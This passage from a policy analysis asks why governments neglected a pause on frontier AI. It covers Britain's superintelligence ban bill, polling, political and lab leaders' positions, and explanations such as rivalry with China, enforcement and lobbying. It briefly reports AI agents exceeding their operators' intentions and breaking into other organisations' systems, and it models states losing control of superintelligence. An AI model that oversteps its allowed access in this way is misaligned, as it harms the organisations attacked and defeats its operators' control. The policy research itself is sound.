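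Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and over the summer AI agents belonging to several organisations did things their operators had not intended. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons on 7 September that the AI Security Institute was one of these organisations (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

The next day Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. He told MPs that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from backbenchers very rarely pass.

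ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards building one would commit an offence. Individuals would face up to life in prison, and companies would face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater. A court would have to order the model destroyed.

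The draft would also require ministers to list four "precursor skills", exercised without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Deliberately making a system materially better at any of these would count as working towards superintelligence, as would automating AI research. If a training run produced such an improvement by accident, a court would presume that the developer had taken a substantial risk. Frontier models have been getting better at hacking with each generation, so the bill might stop much of the frontier development done in Britain, which would bring it closer to a pause than its title suggests.

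One clause bears directly on scaling policies. A person accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work followed "codes of practice, self-regulatory commitments" or other voluntary arrangements for limiting the risk. For the reckless offence, a court would consider extra precautions the developer took to prevent superintelligence, but not those meant to manage it once it exists. The drafters thus used capability thresholds, as scaling policies do, but removed the permission those policies give developers to continue with safeguards.

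Figueiredo (2026) reported that day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government had declined to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

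Five days later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added to the pressure. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of a "power to stop", controls on training and a legal right of access to models.

Burnham's own statement came on 30 November, and its tone was very different from Kendall's. He warned that AI was approaching a point where systems could improve themselves without human direction, called this "a dangerous tipping point", and wanted nations to "draw a line in the sand" (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20, built on four guardrails:

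1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He did not mention a pause, a ban or Sobel's bill. The third guardrail assumes that developers will carry on and manage the risks themselves, with outsiders checking. This is close to the idea behind a scaling policy. If made binding, the first guardrail could require developers to halt systems that nobody can control, but he did not say what should happen to a developer who fails to meet it.

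### How effective was the campaign?

Most of the evidence on this comes from supporters of the campaign. lgonza and their co-author disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also disclose that ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft.

By one count, ControlAI gained 125 signatories between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, with about three full-time advisers holding more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The same source places ControlAI at or near the top for speed in a comparison with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year.

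The ranking looks less certain once the signatories are broken down by legislature. Only 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. The campaign therefore signed up fewer than 50 MPs in 16 months, whereas the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 in about a year. The authors reasonably reply that the People's Pledge had public opinion and much of the press behind it, while superintelligence was an almost unknown subject.

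Signatures are also a poor measure of influence on ministers. By one count, ministers in the technology department held 314 documented meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, none of them with ControlAI. The campaign did get superintelligence debated and an amendment and a bill drafted. It is hard to credit the campaign with Burnham's change of tone, because the agents' misbehaviour over the summer and a suspected AI-enabled attack on the benefits department are simpler explanations.

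### Did company policies help ministers to say no?

The table rates the three kinds of halt in these British exchanges.

| Kind of halt | By December 2025 | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International pause on frontier models | Raised by outsiders | Recorded in an official text, when Kendall rejected pausing AI |
| Ban on superintelligence | Formally put to parliamentarians | Drafted into a bill |
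| Emergency shutdown power | No amendment yet | Drafted into an amendment |

The ban and the shutdown power both meet the first test. From January 2026, members argued over both in Parliament as real options, though no minister treated a ban as one. The second test is also met, because British governments had by then known about capability thresholds for more than two years.

The critics' case is weak on the third point. Lloyd, Kendall and Burnham did not cite company policies as a reason to reject a halt. Ministers instead relied on the government's own testing for reassurance. A critic could say that this testing serves the same purpose, because it lets a minister sound vigilant while development continues, and Leong's "red lines" with no stated consequence would be a good example. But Sunak's government set up the institute to avoid relying on companies' word, so the institute is poor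 evidence that company policies had influence.

On the fourth test, ministers had preferred to leave AI to existing regulators since the March 2023 white paper, before any scaling policy existed. By January 2026 the government had still not published even a consultation on the binding rules in its manifesto, so it was not going to ban superintelligence, whatever companies had promised.

The campaign's choices fit the critics' wider argument better. ControlAI wanted a ban but asked lawmakers to sign something weaker, much as Leahy and Gabe had accused safety advocates of doing in 2023. The weaker request does not seem to have exhausted support for a ban, since more than 70 parliamentarians wrote in favour of one nine months after the coalition reached 100.

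## How much support a pause had

Responsible scaling policies could have displaced a pause only if it had support. Pollsters began asking the public within days of the March 2023 letter, and most Americans said they favoured a pause. People with the power to order one were much harder to persuade.

### Polls on a six-month pause

On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity'". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% moderately supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

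The wording gave the signatories' reasons and nobody else's, so YouGov tested whether that had mattered. Between 7 and 11 April it randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question:

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The original wording | 61% | 19% |
| The original wording plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |

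Leading wording cannot explain most of the support. Each version went to only about 330 people, so differences of a few points mean little. Support for the original wording was eight points lower than a week earlier, perhaps because the letter was no longer fresh news or because YouGov had changed the preceding questions.

A broader halt was less popular. In an Ipsos poll from around the same time, 44% of Americans surveyed favoured a temporary government ban on the use of AI systems until people understood them better.

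### Polls on slowing AI

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank Daniel Colson founded to advocate oversight of AI's catastrophic risks, paid YouGov to survey 1,001 US voters in July 2023. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. The institute said it would use polls to press lawmakers to act.

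Another survey that year produced a lower figure. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were unsure. The remaining 30% thought the pace was fine, but many of them might have picked "slow down" if their only other choice had been to speed up.

Worry about speed seems to have grown since. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 19% were content with the pace. In late September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the whole population. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" and 27% "about right".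 About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A week earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported that a clear majority supported the bill. Both results can be right if people prefer a slowdown but will accept a pause when one is described to them.

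### The October 2025 poll on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the best-known poll on banning superintelligence and released it days before launching its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. The institute reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone proves that people can control it safely. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, splits this into 30% for "never" and 34% for "only once safe" in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

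Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. It said supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, which was fair. It also said many researchers believed expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which probably alarmed some respondents.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which went well beyond the data. In the poll, 5% wanted superintelligence developed as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes people who were happy for companies to build it through normal business processes and people with no clear view.

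The same poll found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe and 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents could support more than one approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results, reports that an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among people who knew least about what AI can do. In that group, 39% supported unrestricted development. Some of them probably supported both, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever the pollster described.

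Pollsters without a campaign to support found less alarm. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults that same October and concluded that they had "mixed views", seeing both risks and benefits. The survey asked about AI in general, though, and people can welcome today's AI while fearing superintelligence.

### British polls

YouGov polled the British public for ControlAI shortly before the Bletchley summit. It found that 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

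Miotti and Wasil then cited this poll and the AI Policy Institute's as evidence of "strong support" for their proposals, including the global cap on computing power, but none of the results they listed was about that cap. They also put support for slowing AI at 82%, while the figure in the institute's own announcement was 72%.

By contrast, a poll published by a think tank with the opposite leaning found the public almost evenly split. When the pollster mentioned the possible drawbacks of caution, 39% of British adults put staying at the frontier first and 43% put responsible development first (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation, which falls well short of a pause.

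### How much voters cared

Politicians respond to issues that decide votes, and in 2023 AI was not one of them. When the AI Policy Institute published its first poll, it called AI "less salient as a political issue than other topics". In the Ipsos survey, 71% of Americans were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and society, while 85% were concerned about crime and 86% about hacking and data breaches. 28% were very concerned about AI, compared with around 40% for other issues.

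Even among nine possible causes of human extinction, AI ranked fifth in YouGov's second April poll. Of those polled, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 66% each for nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for pandemics and 52% for climate change.

The British petition for a worldwide moratorium suggests that few people would act on their opinion. It had 48 signatures in late October 2023, according to Campaign for AI Safety, though 60% of the British public told YouGov that month that they wanted a global ban. Signing a petition takes only a minute, but the campaign was tiny, so few people may have heard of it.

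This had changed by the autumn of 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that seven weeks before the US midterm elections, legislators had realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI, and were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session. But neither party was clearly identified with the issue. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

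### What voters chose when safeguards were on offer

Most of these polls asked about a halt on its own. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The "ban" in these questions was close to a pause, because it would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe.

| Choice | Result |
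|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards or ban | Standards, 66% to 21% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | Government, 62% to 24% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose compulsory standards instead. Support for a ban on local data centres fell similarly, from 57% to 38%. I think this is the best evidence that a threshold-and-safeguard approach can draw public support away from a halt.

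The poll supports the critics less than it first seems to, because the option that beat the ban was government-led standards set in law. Voters clearly preferred these to company-led standards, such as scaling policies. The institute also favours regulation, and it described the standards generously, as guardrails that would prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. Miotti and Wasil had argued in 2023 that no such safeguards existed for the most dangerous systems. A voter who believed them might well have chosen the ban, since 82% in the poll agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it.

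### Politicians

No head of government, serving minister or party leader in Britain, the United States, Italy, Canada, South Korea or China is on record as endorsing a pause on frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. Nor is the head of any EU institution. A remark in a minor interview could have gone unnoticed, but campaigners had strong reason to publicise an endorsement from anyone important. Josephine Teo chaired a roundtable where the idea was raised, and Pasquale Stanzione signed the 2023 letter, but he was a regulator, not a minister.

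Politicians were more willing to support limits on AI after they had left office. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines included former heads of state. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence included AI scientists, celebrities, faith leaders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Viscount Camrose signed ControlAI's milder statement only after he stopped being a minister.

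The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of American national security professionals, many of them retired from senior posts. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported that survey too.

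Some serving leaders began to call for restraint in the race to superintelligence at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but wanted practical solutions. Trump, the leader who mattered most, had already refused. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about "things that won't happen", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

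### Laboratory leaders

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted, but not the letter asking for a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

Demis Hassabis went further in January 2026. By Lord Hunt's account, he said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in. Because of that condition, the remark required nothing of Google DeepMind, but campaigners could still quote it. Anthropic set out similar conditions in June. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) is a misleading headline, because the company was describing what a real pause would take. Several major companies, above all in the US and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

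OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

On 12 September Amodei published a plan for slowing development, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed it, according to Berkowitz. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to look after its own safety, and that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.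 By November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Between 2023 and 2026, the companies' leaders moved a long way towards supporting a slowdown, but a government that wanted a pause could not have cited any of them as an unconditional supporter.

### Was there hidden support for a pause?

Critics of scaling policies can accept most of this and still argue that a pause had latent support. They can say that the public was willing to back one, but officials followed experts, who asked for thresholds instead. On this view, if METR, Karnofsky and others had asked for a pause, politicians would have found that voters agreed.

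The polls make this plausible, and so does ControlAI's experience in Britain, where about half of the uncommitted politicians it met later signed its statement. Direct requests can work, but the statement asked only for binding regulation, which may have been easier to support than a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's experience suggests that scaling policies did not displace a pause. It called for a pause in 2023, before any company had a scaling policy to offer as an alternative, and had tens of thousands of signatures, worldwide press coverage and favourable polls. Governments rejected the request or changed the subject. If more safety organisations had joined, the request might have been harder to ignore, but they would have faced the same officials, and voters who cared more about crime than AI.

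Events in 2026 don't settle the matter. Politicians started drafting bills for a halt after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and gave the issue far more attention after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Meanwhile, data centres were becoming unpopular and laboratory leaders were asking for a slowdown. Any of these might have increased support, but only the laboratory leaders' requests resemble what the critics had in mind, which was insiders telling politicians to slow down.

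In April 2023, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* showed 300 US residents news items about the dangers of AI, some of them arguing for a pause, and asked how likely they were to vote for a moratorium. Each survey had only 50 people, so the study could have detected only large changes. A larger experiment could randomly vary whether safety researchers ask for a pause or for thresholds, then record whether people write to their representatives.

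Officials' notes would be even better evidence, since the critics' claim is mainly about governments. If civil servants preparing for Bletchley asked safety researchers whether they wanted a pause, and were told that thresholds would be enough, the exchange would be in their minutes. Leahy and Gabe described hearing much the same in their meetings in 2023, but no government has published such minutes.

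## Other explanations for governments' neglect of a pause

Officials who turned down a pause talked about China, innovation, enforcement and the need to know more, and rarely mentioned companies' safeguards. But people sometimes give a respectable reason in place of the real one. Governments' actions before anyone asked them for a pause are better evidence, as are cases where the reason they gave should have led them to act differently.

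### Competition with China and between allies

A government that stops its own companies while a rival carries on may lose its lead. If that risk explains why governments neglected a pause, the countries closest to the frontier should have refused one most firmly, and countries with no frontier developer should have found one easier to support.

The United States was already acting on its rivalry with China before the March 2023 pause letter. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, at some cost to its own chip makers. The Pentagon officials who rejected a pause in May 2023 were applying an existing policy.

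China's advisers reason in much the same way. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Chinese experts had already told the state-run Global Times that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who ruled out a moratorium both aimed to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The export controls make that suspicion easy to understand, and Amodei wants Washington to keep them while seeking coordination with Beijing.

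Still, rivalry is a weaker argument against a short pause than officials made it sound. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets about 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. On those numbers, a six-month American pause would have shortened the lead without ending it. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a later period, when AI does much of its own research, so they do not measure China's position in 2023.

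Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute. In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, which harms both sides. A state does better by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

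C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

where

- C is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- W is how much the loser of the race gives up, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything);
- s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85;
- σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and who;
- P is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike, which is one half for evenly matched states.

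A similar formula gives the higher value of C at which a state would pause even while its rival raced. For evenly matched states, the two formulas give these values:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
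| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |

Suppose the assumptions in the top row hold and both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, but neither would pause first. If they thought losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, each would race even if the other had stopped.

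A bigger lead makes P smaller for the leader, which lowers the cost at which it should want to pause, so the country in front should be easier to persuade. American officials in 2023 believed they were in front, so fear of China explains their refusal only if they also thought the lead was small or the risk of losing control was low. The model assumes a one-off contest between two unified states, and Roussel and colleagues concede that real governments also compete at home, for example to win the next election.

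Rivalry with China best fits the US federal government's record and the British technology secretary's April 2026 speech against pausing. It fits Canada and Italy poorly, because neither took up a pause even though neither had a frontier developer to protect. In the EU, the governments that resisted rules for powerful models worried about keeping up with American companies as well as Chinese ones.

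Rivalry also did not stop the Trump administration from halting American products. In June 2026 it banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar 2026). It had to use export-control law because the country had no safety law written for AI. The administration briefly put a specific danger ahead of keeping the American lead, which it had not done in response to a general warning about future models.

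### Growth and investment

Governments also wanted the growth they expected from AI, and several had committed to pursuing it before the letter appeared. A 2017 Chinese plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Britain's 2021 national strategy aimed to make the country an AI superpower, and a week before the date on the letter, the government budgeted about £900 million for computing power, partly for AI research. A six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would hardly have affected that spending, but ministers who endorsed one would have sent investors the opposite message.

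If governments neglected a pause for the sake of economic growth, they should also have refused milder measures, most firmly when the most money was at stake. The summits in Paris and New Delhi fit this prediction, as does South Korea's reluctance to enforce even small fines. The EU fits only in part, because France, Germany and Italy used the growth argument against binding rules for powerful models but failed to prevent them.

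Private money has since become a much larger obstacle to a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. The paper argues that investors have priced those commitments on the expectation of fast progress and will not let the companies slow down.

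The timing fits this explanation poorly. In April 2023 Sam Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, a small fraction of what Anthropic has since committed. A pause would have been far cheaper then, but governments showed no more interest in one. Legislators in Washington and London drafted bills for a halt only in 2026, when investment was larger than ever. Investment may stop such a bill from passing, but it does not explain why a pause was off the agenda before then.

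### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

Senator Booker, the participants in Josephine Teo's roundtable at Bletchley and Lord Tarassenko all doubted that governments could enforce a pause. In 2023 they had little information about how a pause could be enforced. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a "public and verifiable" pause without describing how anyone would verify it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the methods twenty months later, for the case in which the United States and China might try to cheat each other. To confirm that a country is not running a large training run, inspectors would:

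1. find the country's AI chips, either by visiting data centres and counting them or by having chips report their own location;
2. set aside facilities too small to matter;
3. check that the remaining ones are doing something else.

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. The last step is the hardest. One option is to rerun a sample of a data centre's work in a computing facility that both sides trust. Another is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones can run a model that answers users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Most of the methods needed years of research and development, though Scher and Thiergart thought one kind of tamper-proof device could be ready to fit to existing chips in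 less than two years.

One survey concluded that verification was probably feasible even at short notice, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. This is evidence against the claim that nobody could check a pause. But because the survey assumed political will from the outset, it doesn't show whether doubts about verification had weakened governments' will.

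A longer pause would probably be harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a halt that works by capping the computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and estimates of the yearly saving range from threefold to sixtyfold. Governments would therefore probably have to restrict research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months. The six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 was close to the easy case, at a time when very few companies could train the models it would have covered.

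Gan gives another reason why longer pauses are harder to police. Computing power keeps growing while everyone complies, so the longer a pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

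An international pause lasting years would have been hard to enforce, but that explains less about why governments neglected a short pause or a halt within a single country. Washington enforced its June 2026 ban on the two Anthropic models, and OpenAI obeyed Italy's order within two days. Rival states have also solved harder enforcement problems. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites.

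If enforcement had been the main obstacle to a pause, the obvious next step for governments worried about AI would have been to pay for work on enforcement. The summit agreements provided for testing models, but none provided for checking that a country had stopped training them.

### Disagreement among experts

Officials who hear conflicting advice may decide to gather evidence before they act, and a minister could find distinguished scientists on either side of the debate about AI's risks. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. That is alarming, but about half or more put the chance lower.

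Experts who took the danger seriously also disagreed about whether a pause would reduce it. Some argued in 2023 that researchers learn to control AI by testing methods on the strongest models available, so a freeze at the level of GPT-4 would hold back safety work too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pausing "made little sense back then", because the models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. He runs a company that a pause would have constrained, but he made his argument against an earlier pause in an essay calling for a slowdown.

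This explanation predicts that governments will fund testing first and tighten rules as the evidence comes in. Much of the record fits this. Sunak answered the question of a moratorium by saying that nobody understood the technology well, and then set up an institute to study it. Newsom asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and signed a milder law after his working group reported.

Roussel and colleagues treat the new safety institutes and the early summits as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would bring a moratorium closer. They leave out the Paris summit, where the same governments turned towards adoption. Governments can also become more worried without wanting a halt. After AI agents misbehaved in the summer of 2026, Burnham proposed outside checks on developers, and the European Commission asked companies for documents.

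Governments' preference for seeing evidence of danger before acting is hard to separate from the idea behind responsible scaling, because a company that promises to stop when its tests find danger implies that officials can safely wait for the tests. But the preference came first. In March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy, British ministers were already planning a central team to monitor AI risks.

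### Industry lobbying

Companies that build frontier models had an interest in preventing a pause and access to the officials who could order one. If lobbying caused governments to neglect a pause, we would expect companies to have argued against it in private and officials to have repeated their arguments.

There is good evidence that AI companies lobbied over measures weaker than a pause. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the companies that build products on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to change SB 1047, and Anthropic had some success.

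Lobbying and rivalry with China also overlap as explanations. The same paper describes the race with China as a rhetorical tool for large technology companies. A senator who cites China may have reached that view independently or heard it from a company. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development" and keep their advantage in computing power, and OpenAI had earlier invoked China in opposing California's bill.

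AI developers' spending does not suggest a large lobbying campaign in 2023. OpenAI disclosed about $260,000 of federal lobbying that year and $1.76 million in 2024. Larger companies spent far more, but their lobbying covered many subjects. The first refusals came within weeks of the letter, before a pause was close enough to adoption that anyone needed to lobby against it.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for a slowdown, and Trump refused. Garekar reports that Trump called their warnings "a hoax" during a live telephone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all three companies. Trump could have been listening to one part of the industry over another. But the leading developers asked for a slowdown and did not get one, so their opposition in 2023 was probably not what prevented a pause.

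### The lack of a detailed proposal

In 2023 nobody gave governments a draft treaty or bill for a pause that they could amend. The March letter had no numerical threshold, no legal basis and no rule for ending a moratorium. ControlAI's plan for a global cap on computing power came in October and was still an outline. Barnett bases his halt on an international agreement that dates from 2025. A more detailed scheme, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, followed in 2026. In Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and train models only in audited data centres.

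Anthropic's scaling policy, by contrast, included tests, a threshold and a list of safeguards. This let British officials preparing for the Bletchley summit in September 2023 turn it into guidance within weeks.

This explanation fits the fact that Congress and Parliament seriously discussed a halt only after someone had drafted one. It does not explain the refusals that followed. Congress had the text of two bills in 2026 but was not expected to pass either, and the British government declined to support Sobel's proposal.

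The lack of a draft could be an effect of responsible scaling. The people best able to write a workable pause in 2023 included METR's staff, Karnofsky and Christiano, who knew how to define and test dangerous capabilities, but they worked on scaling policies instead. They might not have worked on a pause otherwise, since Christiano thought a lasting global one was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did want a halt, and it still didn't produce a draft agreement until 2025.

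### Did scaling policies cause the refusal or follow from it?

Leahy and Gabe agreed with the promoters of scaling policies that many people chose these policies because they thought a stop was politically out of reach. In June 2026, Amodei similarly explained why he and others had asked for modest measures. The disagreement is over whether scaling policies only filled the gap left after governments had ruled out a pause, or whether they made it easier for governments to keep ruling one out.

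Rivalry between states and confidence in company safeguards could both have discouraged a pause, as the game described by Roussel and colleagues shows. Suppose two evenly matched states believe that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. In the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, both will want a joint pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If company safeguards persuade them that the risk is only 5%, this threshold rises to 2.9. A government that believed in the safeguards would therefore have to consider losing control almost twice as bad before it wanted a pause, whether or not the safeguards worked. It would still publicly cite rivalry as its reason for not pausing.

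Malhotra and colleagues found the effect in environmental policy only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. Before Bletchley, the White House commitments came much closer to that level of participation than scaling policies did, with 15 signatories in 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). If company promises reassured anyone that early, the White House commitments are the more likely cause, and they contained neither capability thresholds nor a promise to stop.

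*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study in economics, adds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay fits the American record on binding rules fairly well, but it fits a pause less well, because governments had set that idea aside before there was any pause policy to delay.

The clearest statement from an official came late, in September 2026. On 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, warned against Congress imposing an "emergency moratorium" (quoted in Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that "if they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He then said the country could not have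 a moratorium because it would lose its edge to China.

Johnson used both explanations. He ruled out a moratorium because of China, and he thought self-regulation made a government-ordered slowdown unnecessary. This is the false comfort that critics predicted in 2023, and Johnson had the power to block a bill. But he did not mention thresholds or scaling policies, and by then Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. He seems to have been expressing a general trust in companies that American politicians held long before 2023. His trust had limits, since he also wanted independent auditors.

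His argument and a scaling policy leave the same problem unsolved. As *Who Can Say No?* points out, each company can slow itself but not the others.

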